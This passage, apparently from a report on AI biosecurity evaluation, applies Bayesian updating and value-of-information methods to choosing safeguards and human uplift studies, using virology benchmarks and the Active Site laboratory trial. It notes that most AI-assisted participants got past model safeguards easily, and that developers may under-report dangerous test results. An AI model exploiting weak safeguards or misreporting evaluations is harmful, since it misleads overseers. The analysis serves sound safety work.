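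Models working alone do better still, though sources disagree about how much. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and measured 52.0%, averaged over at least ten runs, the highest score it had recorded. A month later, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave a range of 55 to 61% for the latest models, without naming them or explaining how they were scored. SecureBio's figure is safer to use because SecureBio wrote the test and describes its method. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also gives 52% for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, but that score covers only the questions without images.

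| Who answered | Score | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet only | 5.1% | 60 of the 322 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Virologists without AI | 22.1% | Those in their own areas | Epoch AI |
| Beginners with AI | 27.7% | 60 of the 322 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) alone | 52.0% | Full test | SecureBio |
| Beam alone | 52% | Text-only questions | Reflection AI |

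GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken this test, so a pass mark of "better than the experts" can no longer separate one leading model from another. But the raw score still has room to rise, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so it can track progress for a while longer.

The developer needs to know how many harmless models would also beat the experts. Epoch AI thought that beating the experts made concerns about uplift especially credible, because the test is hard and targets practical know-how. But the models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also had strong benchmark scores, and they gave no significant uplift over the whole procedure. If those models were harmless, the share of harmless models that pass is closer to the 80% of the saturated case than to the 20% of the sharp one.

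### A study between the benchmark and the laboratory

The study by Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, comes closer to real use than a benchmark does and is much cheaper than a laboratory trial. Participants earned $28 an hour for written questions and $50 for programming tasks, so their total pay would have been less than $100,000 even if they had all used every hour allowed. That figure excludes staff time and the cost of writing the questions.

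The study used eight task sets. Five were banks of biology questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and one was Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects. The other two were longer computer tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot, the longest of which had a 13-hour limit. The group with AI could use leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

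Beginners with AI did better than the group without it on seven of the eight sets. They scored 41.3% against 10.4% on questions about dangerous human pathogens, and 77.8% against 16.7% on one task about designing DNA fragments. Experts took four of the sets, and beginners with AI beat them on three. The experts did better on the fourth, molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%.

The exception was a long virology task, on which the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the key paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, part of the benefit beginners got from AI elsewhere was help finding information, and an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less. The evidence for this is weak because the task's instructions also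 left out a section by mistake.

The headline result, that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Using 4.16 as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be a mistake, because it compares people who have AI with people who don't, and the rule needs a comparison between dangerous and harmless models.

Suppose the developer thinks that 90% of dangerous models would produce a gain this large on computer tasks, and that 45% of harmless ones would too, because beginners can do well on such tasks and still fail in the lab. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises an invented prior of 25% to 40%. If the study had found no such gain, the probability would have fallen to about 6%. Like a benchmark, a computer-based study is better at ruling danger out than at confirming it, but it is more informative in both directions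 than a saturated benchmark.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written benchmarks, computer-based studies and laboratory work. It recommends measuring separately how far AI helps people find information, plan, solve problems, carry out physical work and recover from failure. A developer that does this can update its estimate for each kind of help and see which kind its evidence doesn't cover.

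Almost 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This finding matters more for r, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's policy had assumed that the company would be able to tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, with most of its quick tests saturated, Anthropic wrote that the capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It said some models were clearly approaching a threshold, but it had no way to be sure that they had passed it.

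Biology is its example of the "zone of ambiguity". Passing the quick tests settles little there because, by Bayes' rule, a pass with a likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes the probability. A company whose estimate is 27% can neither reassure a worried outsider nor convince a sceptical one.

The ambiguity did little harm to Anthropic's decision about its own models, since it could switch on safeguards as a precaution. It did more harm to Anthropic's hope of using evidence from the policy's thresholds to persuade governments and rival companies to act. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made for a weak public case. A probability high enough for one company to filter its own product may be far too low to justify rules for a whole industry, because the rules cost more and so have a higher switching point.

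When test results are ambiguous, running more quick tests helps only if the new tests measure something the old ones missed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A developer can use Bayes' rule to combine test results by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if each ratio accounts for the results before it. If the invented developer's model passes three sharp tests and the developer multiplies the odds by 4.5 each time, the probability climbs from 25% to 60%, then 87%, then 97%. But if the second and third tests are near copies of the first, a model that passes one will almost certainly pass the others, and the probability should stay near 60%.

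Real tests usually fall between exact duplicates and fully independent tests. Suppose that, among models that passed the first test, 95% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the harmless ones also pass the second. The second pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19 and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 60% to 64%.

Saturated tests can mislead in the same way, and the error is harder to notice because each update is small. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from ten passes, at 1.125 each, would raise the invented developer's probability from 25% to 52%. If all ten tests draw on the same textbook knowledge, the probability should be barely above 27%.

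The published benchmarks overlap a good deal. SecureBio describes both its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test as "modelled after" the Virology Capabilities Test, and it lists almost the same topics for the pathogen and virology tests. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all three, with 52.0% on virology, 56.2% on molecular biology and 64.7% on pathogens. A model that did well on the virology test was already likely to do well on the other two, so these results are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

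The number of tests a company lists is a poor guide to how much they reveal. Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but the longer list is better only to the extent that its tests differ from one another. Epoch AI also points out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since bad results bring extra safety work. If a company may have left out the tests on which its model looked most dangerous, outsiders should be less reassured by the good results it published.

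The simplest precaution is to group the tests by what they measure, such as textbook knowledge, practical problem-solving, and computer tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself, and assign one likelihood ratio to each group. Agent tasks are useful because they draw on partly different skills. On one of SecureBio's agent benchmarks, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple coding mistakes, which a multiple-choice test would not have exposed. Results from different groups will still be somewhat related, so a careful developer will move the ratios closer to 1 before multiplying them.

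### Stating a range when experts disagree

The 90%, 80% and 20% in these examples are invented. A real developer has no collection of models known to be dangerous from which to measure such figures, so it has to ask experts. It helps to ask them how likely the model would be to score this well if it gave dangerous uplift, and how likely if it didn't.

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, in which experts typically estimate separately, discuss their differences and then revise their answers in private. Estimating separately first stops the most senior person from setting everyone else's figure. Because few people know both AI and the field where harm might occur, they also explore using language models as additional estimators, after checking them against human experts. Models trained on much the same text could easily give estimates that are not independent, so adding more of them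 may add little information.

The experts will also disagree about the prior. Some will point out that AI has been around for years without anybody using it in a biological attack. Murray and colleagues accept that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous. In the invented example, there is a 50% chance that somebody attempts an attack, and a dangerous model raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, so it causes one extra successful attack per 1,000 service periods on average. A period without a successful attack is therefore almost as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.999.

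Suppose three experts put the prior at 15%, 25% and 40% and agree about how the two invented tests behave. Their posteriors would be as follows.

| Invented example: prior | Pass, sharp test | Fail, sharp test | Pass, saturated test | Fail, saturated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44% | 2% | 17% | 8% |
| 25% | 60% | 4% | 27% | 14% |
| 40% | 75% | 8% | 43% | 25% |

After the sharp test, the three experts still hold different probabilities but agree on the decision, because a pass puts them all above the switching point and a fail puts them all below it. After a pass on the saturated test, one expert is at 17% and would choose ordinary safeguards, while the other two are above 25% and would choose strong ones.

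The developer should find out what the experts disagree about before it reports a range. If they all accepted the 25% prior but their estimates of the share of harmless models that pass the saturated test ranged from 60% to 90%, their probabilities after a pass would range from 25% to 33%. Their different priors produce a much wider range, from 17% to 43%, so another meeting about benchmark quality would do little to narrow it.

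If the developer trusts the three experts equally, it needs only the average of their posteriors to choose safeguards today, because expected losses rise linearly with p. After a pass on the saturated test, that average is 29%. At 29%, strong safeguards are better by about $3 million, a thin margin on a $20 million outlay.

The record should still give the full range, with each expert's prior and estimated pass rates beside it, for example "29%, with experts between 17% and 43%, mainly because they started from different priors." This is more useful to the decision-maker than "we cannot rule out uplift", which the experts at 17% and 43% could both accept. Forecasters have misjudged the results of human studies before, so a range that all the experts find comfortable is probably too narrow. The developer will need the ends of the range as well as the average when it considers a human study,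 because a study can be worth its price at one end and not at the other.

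## Calculate what a study could be worth

After a model passes the saturated test, the three experts put the chance of dangerous uplift at 17%, 27% and 43%. Each can calculate what a human study would be worth at their own probability and compare that with the study's price. It makes sense to start with a hypothetical study that is never wrong, because if even that isn't worth the price, no real study will be.

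### Knowing for certain

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much a decision-maker's expected loss would fall if they learned the truth before choosing. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard applied it to a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. With his numbers, learning the lowest rival bid in advance was worth 27 times as much to the company as learning its own costs.

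Health economists have since turned the theory into a routine method, and ISPOR, their professional society, published a two-part guide to it in 2020. In the second part, Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, define EVPI in terms of payoffs. In terms of losses, the formula is

EVPI = min E[loss] − E[min loss]

where "min" picks the action with the lowest loss and E averages over everything that might be true. For min E[loss], the developer averages first and then picks one action, as it must when it doesn't know the truth. For E[min loss], it picks the best action for each possible truth and then averages.

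With perfect information, the invented developer would use strong safeguards on a dangerous model, losing $40 million, and ordinary ones on a harmless model, losing nothing. Its expected loss would be 40p, in millions of dollars. Without the information, it would use ordinary safeguards below the switching point and lose 100p, or strong ones above it and lose 20 + 20p. So the EVPI is

- 100p − 40p = 60p when p is below 25%
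- 20 + 20p − 40p = 20(1 − p) when p is above 25%

Both formulas give $15 million when p is 25%, and the value is lower at any other p. So no study of this question can be worth more than $15 million to this developer.

Below the switching point, information helps by catching a dangerous model that the developer would have released with ordinary safeguards. Each catch prevents $80 million of harm and costs $20 million in safeguards, which is where the 60 comes from. Above the switching point, the expected harm is large enough that the developer would pay for the safeguards without a study. Information can then save only the $20 million the developer would have wasted on a harmless model, so D is no longer in the formula.

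The EVPI is quick to calculate and can rule out a study early. In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, the first part of the guide, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) advise stopping if the EVPI is less than the cost of research. Suppose a human study would cost the invented developer $1.9 million. If p is below about 3% or above about 90%, the EVPI is less than that, so the developer can reject the study without assessing how good it would be.

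### A study that can be wrong

A real study sometimes misses a danger or reports one that isn't there. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected saving from one particular study of this kind, before subtracting its cost:

EVSI = min E[loss] − E[min E[loss | result]]

The developer sees the result, updates its probability, picks the best action given that probability, and averages over the results it might see.

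Suppose the invented study has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. A report of uplift then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16, and a report of no uplift has a ratio of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If p is 25%, the calculation goes as follows.

- The chance that the study reports uplift is 23.75%. The probability of danger then rises to 84%, and the developer uses strong safeguards, with an expected loss of $36.8 million.
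- The chance that it reports no uplift is 76.25%. The probability falls to 6.6%, and the developer uses ordinary safeguards, with an expected loss of $6.6 million.
- The average over the two results is $13.75 million. Without the study the expected loss is $25 million, so the EVSI is $11.25 million.

The same steps give a formula for any p. Below the switching point, the study catches 80% of dangerous models, saving 60 each time, and wrongly triggers safeguards on 5% of harmless ones, wasting 20 each time:

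EVSI = 0.8 × 60p − 0.05 × 20(1 − p) = 49p − 1

Above the switching point, the study lets the developer relax on 95% of harmless models, saving 20 each time, but also makes it relax on 20% of dangerous ones, losing 60 each time:

EVSI = 0.95 × 20(1 − p) − 0.2 × 60p = 19 − 31p

Where a formula gives a negative number, the EVSI is zero.

| Invented example: p before the study | p if it reports uplift | p if it reports no uplift | EVPI ($M) | EVSI ($M) |
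|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5% | 46% | 1% | 3.0 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 64% | 2% | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 84% | 7% | 15.0 | 11.25 |
| 40% | 91% | 12% | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 96% | 24% | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 99% | 65% | 2.0 | 0 |

If the developer starts out 90% sure that the model is dangerous, a report of no uplift still leaves it 65% sure, so it would use strong safeguards whatever the study found. If it starts at 1%, it would use ordinary safeguards either way. If it starts at 60%, a report of no uplift lowers the probability to 24%, barely under the switching point, so changing to ordinary safeguards gains very little.

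### Why information can't have a negative value

When p = 0.9, the formula 19 − 31p gives −8.9, so a developer that has promised to do whatever the study recommends would lose $8.9 million on average by running it. This is because it would sometimes remove its safeguards after a reassuring result that is probably wrong. A developer that uses Bayes' rule would see that the result isn't strong enough to act on, so it would ignore the result and lose nothing.

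Neither EVPI nor EVSI can be negative, because someone who has seen a result can always do what they would have done without it. Choosing after the result therefore can't be worse on average than choosing before it.

The proof assumes one decision-maker who interprets the result correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. It models a person, such as a doctor, who takes advice from an AI system that draws partly on evidence the person already has. If they count that evidence twice, they can make worse decisions than they would have without the advice. A developer could also count evidence twice if a human study reuses the developer's benchmark questions.

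The proof also doesn't cover effects on other people. If details of a study leak and an attacker learns from them, the EVSI doesn't include the harm, so the developer has to add it to the study's cost.

### The commissioning range

The invented study costs $1.9 million. It is worth buying when 49p − 1 and 19 − 31p are both more than 1.9, which happens when p is between about 6% and 55%. This is the study's commissioning range. A cheaper or more accurate study has a wider range. Including the cost of delaying a release while the study runs would narrow the range.

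The range isn't centred on 50%, or even on the switching point. It extends 19 percentage points below 25% and 30 above it.

A cheap test can move the developer into this range or out of it. The invented developer started at 25%, and the two tests from the previous section leave it in very different places:

| Invented example | p after the test | EVSI ($M) | EVSI minus cost ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
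| Pass, sharp test | 60% | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Fail, sharp test | 4% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Pass, saturated test | 27% | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Fail, saturated test | 14% | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Whether the model passed or failed, the developer should commission the study after the saturated test but not after the sharp one. As benchmarks saturate, human studies therefore become more valuable to a developer that is still undecided, even if the studies don't improve.

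When p is 25%, the sharp test alone would save $10.5 million, nearly as much as the human study's $11.25 million. If the developer has already run the sharp test, the study adds only about $0.75 million on average, assuming the study's error rates are the same whether the model passed or failed the test. Amin and colleagues call this added amount the marginal value of a signal, and show that it can be much smaller or much larger than the signal's value alone. People selling a human study will usually quote its value alone, but the developer should base what it pays on how much the study adds to the tests already run.

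The range also helps when experts disagree. After a pass on the saturated test, the study is worth $7.1 million to the expert at 17%, $10.5 million to the one at 27% and $5.7 million to the one at 43%, so all three should vote for it even though they disagree about which safeguards to use today. After a pass on the sharp test, the three are at 44%, 60% and 75%, and only the one at 44% should still want the study, at a value of $5.3 million. If the developer trusts the three equally, it should use their average of about 60%, at which the study is worth about $0.5 million, too little to justify commissioning it.

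### Larger harm can make a study worth less

People often argue that a study must be valuable because the stakes are high. In the next table, p stays at 27%, its value for the developer after a pass on the saturated test, and only the expected harm changes.

| Invented example: D ($M) | Switching point | Choice without a study | EVPI ($M) | EVSI ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | Ordinary | 5.5 | 3.6 |
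| 100 | 25% | Strong | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 12.5% | Strong | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 5% | Strong | 14.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | Strong | 14.5 | 0 |

As D rises from $50 million to $100 million, the study becomes more valuable. After that the EVPI stops rising, because a study can save only the cost of unneeded safeguards, and the EVSI falls, because each wrongly reassuring result does more damage. At $500 million, a report of no uplift would bring p down to 7%, which is still above the switching point. The developer would keep its safeguards on either way, so the study would be worthless.

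If D is $1 billion, a study with the same false-alarm rate would have to detect at least 94% of dangerous models before a reassuring result could justify removing the safeguards. A company that already applies strong safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic does, therefore has less to gain from an ordinary novice trial than you might expect from how worried it is.

### When uplift is a matter of degree

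In the two-column table, a model is either dangerous or harmless. The developer can instead treat uplift as a quantity x, such as the percentage points a model adds to an attacker's chance of success. With the invented figures, each 0.1 point of uplift adds $50 million of expected harm. Strong safeguards prevent $40 million of that, so they are worth their $20 million cost when x is above 0.05 points.

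Suppose the developer's beliefs about x follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that a wrong choice costs more in proportion to how far x is from the threshold. Rothery and colleagues note that exact formulas exist in such cases. For a choice between two actions, the value of a study is

value = k · s · [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

- k is the loss for each unit by which x is on the wrong side of the threshold, here $400 million per percentage point.
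- s is the expected spread of the posterior mean, or how far the developer expects its own best estimate to move when the result arrives.
- z is the distance from the developer's current best estimate to the threshold, divided by s.
- φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under it beyond z.

If σ is the standard deviation of the developer's prior and e is the standard error of the study, then s = σ²/√(σ² + e²). A perfect study has e = 0, so s equals σ. A very noisy study has an s close to zero, because the developer knows in advance that the result won't move its estimate much.

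The part of the formula in square brackets shrinks quickly as z grows.

| Distance from the threshold, in units of s | Share of the peak value that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 7% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Suppose the developer's best estimate is 0.02 points, which is 0.03 points below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A perfect study then has z = 1 and is worth 400 × 0.03 × 0.083, or about $1 million. A realistic study with a standard error of 0.04 points has s = 0.018 and z = 1.67, and is worth only about $140,000. The developer expects the realistic study to move its estimate 60% as far as the perfect one, but the realistic study is worth only 14% as much.

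These figures depend heavily on whether the prior reflects the developer's real uncertainty. If the developer had claimed a standard deviation of 0.015 instead of 0.03, the perfect study would have seemed worth about $50,000 instead of $1 million. An overconfident developer whose estimate is some way from the threshold will therefore reject studies it should commission. The normal curve can also understate a study's value, because it gives very little weight to extreme uplift, which is the main reason people worry about biological risk.

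### Why more uncertainty doesn't always mean more value

If the developer's best estimate stays the same but its uncertainty grows, the value of perfect information can rise but not fall. This partly supports the common belief that the most uncertain questions are the ones to study, but that belief is wrong in several ways.

The EVPI is $10 million when p is 50%, less than the $15 million at 25%, even though 50% is where the developer is most uncertain about whether its model is dangerous. This is because 50% is well above the probability at which strong safeguards become worth their cost.

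Uncertainty can also lie entirely on one side of the threshold, in which case reducing it would not change the decision. Fenwick and colleagues describe a medical treatment whose costs and benefits are very uncertain, although every plausible combination of the two leads to the same decision. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents whose plans go wrong partway through a task. Measuring the damage before acting has value only if the agent thinks the damage could fall on either side of the point where it should start again.

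The value of a study also depends on the other available actions. Fenwick and colleagues imagine five bags, one of which contains $100. Someone who picks without looking wins $20 on average, so finding out which bag holds the money is worth $80. If the person could take a guaranteed $95 instead of a bag, finding the right one would be worth only $5, even though the uncertainty about the bags is the same.

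Finally, a study can resolve only some kinds of uncertainty. Rothery and colleagues define the expected value of *partial* perfect information as the value of learning one uncertain quantity while the rest stay unknown. Suppose the invented developer is at 25% and D is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million. Learning D alone is worth $5 million. Learning whether the model is dangerous is worth $15 million, and so is learning both, because the developer would use strong safeguards on a dangerous model at either value of D. If an uplift study is possible, research on the size of the harm adds nothing to this decision. If not, that research may be the next best option.

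### Expected value or statistical significance

Most trials report whether a difference is statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that health services shouldn't use this test to choose treatments. A health service has to treat patients while it waits for better evidence, so waiting for a significant result means choosing the old treatment. He proposed choosing the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that benefit is, and considering the uncertainty when deciding whether to pay for more research.

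*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance* (2020) gives the usual formula for net benefit, K × Δe − Δc, where Δe is the extra health a new treatment brings, K is what the health service will pay for a unit of health, and Δc is the extra cost. For the invented developer, net benefit is 80p − 20, which is positive whenever p is above the switching point.

Fenwick and colleagues give an example with three treatments, X, Y and Z, and five equally likely scenarios. The average benefits are 11, 13 and 12 units of health, so Y is the best choice, although another treatment would be better in three of the five scenarios. Knowing the true scenario before choosing would raise the average benefit to 15, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 2 units per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, with later benefits discounted, that comes to 943 units, or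 about $47 million at $50,000 a unit. Doctors should prescribe Y now, and the health service should consider research costing up to $47 million.

Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, uses a business example to show how much a significance test can cost. A company is considering an innovation that costs $10,000. Its prior for the benefit is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000, and it can run an experiment before deciding. If the experiment has a standard error of $100,000, the company should halve the estimated benefit, since the prior and the data have equal weight. It should therefore adopt the innovation if the estimate is above $20,000, which is only a fifth of a standard error and far from statistically significant. The experiment is worth about $23,500 if the company follows this rule,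 but only about $10,000 if it insists on a significant result.

The same issue arises in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. The lack of a significant difference after correction didn't show that uplift was zero, and a developer could still have used the result to update its probability that the model was dangerous. How strong the evidence must be to change a developer's decision depends on its starting probability. At 10%, the invented developer should switch to strong safeguards only if the result is at least three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. At 27%, it should keep strong safeguards unless the result is at least 1.125 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. A significance test would require the same evidence of danger in both cases.

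Critics object that expected value leaves out risk aversion. Claxton's rule suits a decision-maker who cares only about averages, and Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge that some economists reject that assumption even for a whole health service. A developer that is more averse to a catastrophe than the expected loss implies can raise D or set its switching point directly. Risk aversion still gives it no reason to adopt the 5% rule, which was not designed to reflect how bad a disaster would be.

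Another reply is that some choices are hard to undo. If a hospital must buy expensive equipment for a new treatment, it may be right to wait for more evidence even if the treatment looks better on average. In AI, publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible, while a company can switch off a classifier in a day. The loss table should therefore add a loss for actions that close off later choices. A developer that does this will demand stronger evidence before publishing weights than before removing a classifier.

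Statistical significance also matters because other people care about it. Fenwick and colleagues point out that value-of-information analysis assumes doctors will adopt whichever treatment is best on average, even without a significant result, and that in practice many don't. An AI company that wants to persuade a regulator faces a similar audience. A larger trial may then be worth more to the company than its EVSI, though research is not always the cheapest way to persuade people.

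The objection to using expected value that applies most strongly to AI companies is that they choose the inputs themselves. A company that prefers to release its model with ordinary safeguards can pick a low prior and a low D and declare almost any trial result reassuring. The 5% rule is crude but harder to manipulate. The best protection is for the company to publish the prior, S and D before the study starts, so outsiders can see how it would act on each result. It should also publish the estimated uplift and its confidence interval, because a government with a larger D may draw a different conclusion from the same data.

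Claxton's argument therefore seems right for the developer's own choice of safeguards, but weaker for what it should publish. Health services have been slow to act on the argument. REF's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, part of the UK's assessment of university research, lists pilot studies and work on research priorities in the United States. But Fenwick and colleagues say that decision-makers still make limited use of value of information analysis, partly because they find it complex and hard to interpret.

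### More than two actions

Adding an action can greatly change the value of a study. In one version of the invented example, D is $10 billion, p is 10%, and holding the model back from the public would cost $150 million. If the developer considers only ordinary and strong safeguards, it will choose strong ones whatever the study finds, so the EVSI is zero.

Without a study, the developer would now hold the model back if the third action were available, because the $150 million loss from doing so is less than the $220 million expected loss under strong safeguards. The study has an 87.5% chance of reporting no uplift. That result would lower p to 2.3% and the expected loss under strong safeguards to about $66 million, so the developer would release the model with those safeguards. If the study reported uplift, the developer would hold the model back. The average loss with the study is about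 $76 million, compared with $150 million without it, so the study is worth about $74 million.

This much is still possible by hand. When there are several actions, uncertain values of D and r, and a study that reports a number instead of a yes or no, simulation is easier. A spreadsheet can calculate the EVPI in four steps, adapted here from Rothery and colleagues:

1. Draw one value at random for each uncertain quantity, such as the uplift, the chance that somebody attempts an attack, and the share of harm that gets past the safeguards.
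2. Calculate the loss for every action with those values, and repeat for perhaps 10,000 draws.
3. Average each action's losses over all the draws. The lowest average is the expected loss of choosing now.
4. Find the lowest loss in each draw and average those. Subtract this from the figure in step 3 to get the EVPI.

To calculate the EVSI, the developer simulates the study. For each draw, it treats the drawn uplift as the truth and generates a result that the study might produce, such as the number of people in each group who finish the task. It then updates its prior with that result, works out the expected loss of each action, and records the lowest. The average of these lowest losses replaces the figure from step 4. The developer can do the updating by running a second simulation inside every draw, but this is slow. A faster method uses a single set of draws to fit a curve for each action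 that predicts its loss from the simulated result. The height of the curve at a given result is the action's expected loss after seeing that result.

A common mistake is to make the inner simulation too small, which tends to make the estimate of EVSI too high because the action that looks best in a few draws is sometimes just lucky. Rothery and colleagues also recommend simulating the study as researchers would really run it, including missing data and measurement bias. In an uplift trial, that means accounting for participants who drop out and people in the internet-only group who use a chatbot anyway. A developer that leaves out these problems will overestimate the trial's value and overpay for it.

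Rare disasters also make the estimate unstable. If an attack succeeds in 1 period out of 1,000, then 10,000 draws will contain only about ten successful attacks, and the answer will vary widely from run to run. Putting the expected harm into each draw works better than simulating whether the attack happens. This method is valid if the loss is a sum of products of the uncertain quantities, and if the quantities the developer replaces with their averages don't move together. They sometimes do, since the attackers most likely to try may also be the ones a model helps most. The developer should then draw those quantities jointly, because multiplying their separate averages would understate the harm.

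## Choose a study design and estimate its detection rate and cost

The hypothetical study costs $1.9 million and detects 80% of dangerous models. The cost comes from a real trial, but the detection rate is invented. The real trial would probably have missed a model that doubled beginners' chance of success. A developer has to estimate what a proposed study could detect before it can estimate what the study is worth.

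### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

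All participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus. They received safety training and four hours of general instruction in using chatbots, but no protocols or coaching. They had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks, because making a virus requires all three.

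To keep its expectations from influencing the results, the team had two couriers who had no part in the analysis collect the samples and mix the two groups' work together, so the judges couldn't tell who had used AI. Network blocks kept the internet-only group from using chatbots and stopped participants from emailing or messaging anyone for help.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

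The clearest difference was in cell culture, one of the core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and because the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for their number.

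### What the trial could have detected

Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the study would have had a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if those rates had held. Only nine people completed the sequence, and Active Site explains that one or two lucky participants could change a result based on so few.

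A developer can estimate a trial's detection rate with a normal approximation. The developer divides the expected difference by its standard error, subtracts 1.645 (the cut-off for a test at the 5% level that looks only for improvement) and finds the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the result. Suppose AI raised completion from 12% to 27%, roughly what experts had forecast. The difference is 15 points and the standard error with this many people is 6.4, so the result is 2.34 − 1.645 = 0.70, which corresponds to a 76% chance of detection. If AI instead doubled completion from the 6.6% that the internet-only group achieved, the difference would be 6.6 points, the standard error 4.8, and the chance of detection 39%.

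These detection rates are too high because they rely on an approximation that is unreliable when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues therefore switched to Fisher's exact test, which directly calculates how often chance would divide a handful of successes so unevenly. This more cautious test lowers the two rates to roughly 70% and 30%. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%.

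A trial would need about 250 people in each group, or about 280 with the exact test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than three times the size of this trial.

The next table shows what a detection rate of 0.3 does to the invented study, with the false-alarm rate still at 0.05.

| Invented example: p before the study | Value at a detection rate of 0.8 ($M) | Value at a detection rate of 0.3 ($M) |
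|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 27% | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 0 |

At a price of $1.9 million, the commissioning range narrows from 6–55% to 15–28%. The three experts who looked at the saturated test averaged 29%, just outside the new range. A developer that starts at 27% would lower its probability only to 22% after a report of no uplift.

### Choosing the cut-off

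The false-alarm rate is a design choice, although most trials use 5% by convention. A looser cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose the invented developer runs a trial the size of Active Site's and counts a model as dangerous if it doubles the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. By the normal approximation, the trial performs as follows.

| Invented example: false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Value at p = 10% ($M) | Value at p = 25% ($M) |
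|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 39% | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 53% | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 76% | 0 | 7.6 |

If the probability that the model is dangerous is 25%, relaxing the cut-off from 5% to 25% raises the trial's value by half without adding participants. If the probability is 10%, the same change makes the trial worthless, because most positive results would be false alarms. The developer should therefore estimate this probability before choosing a cut-off.

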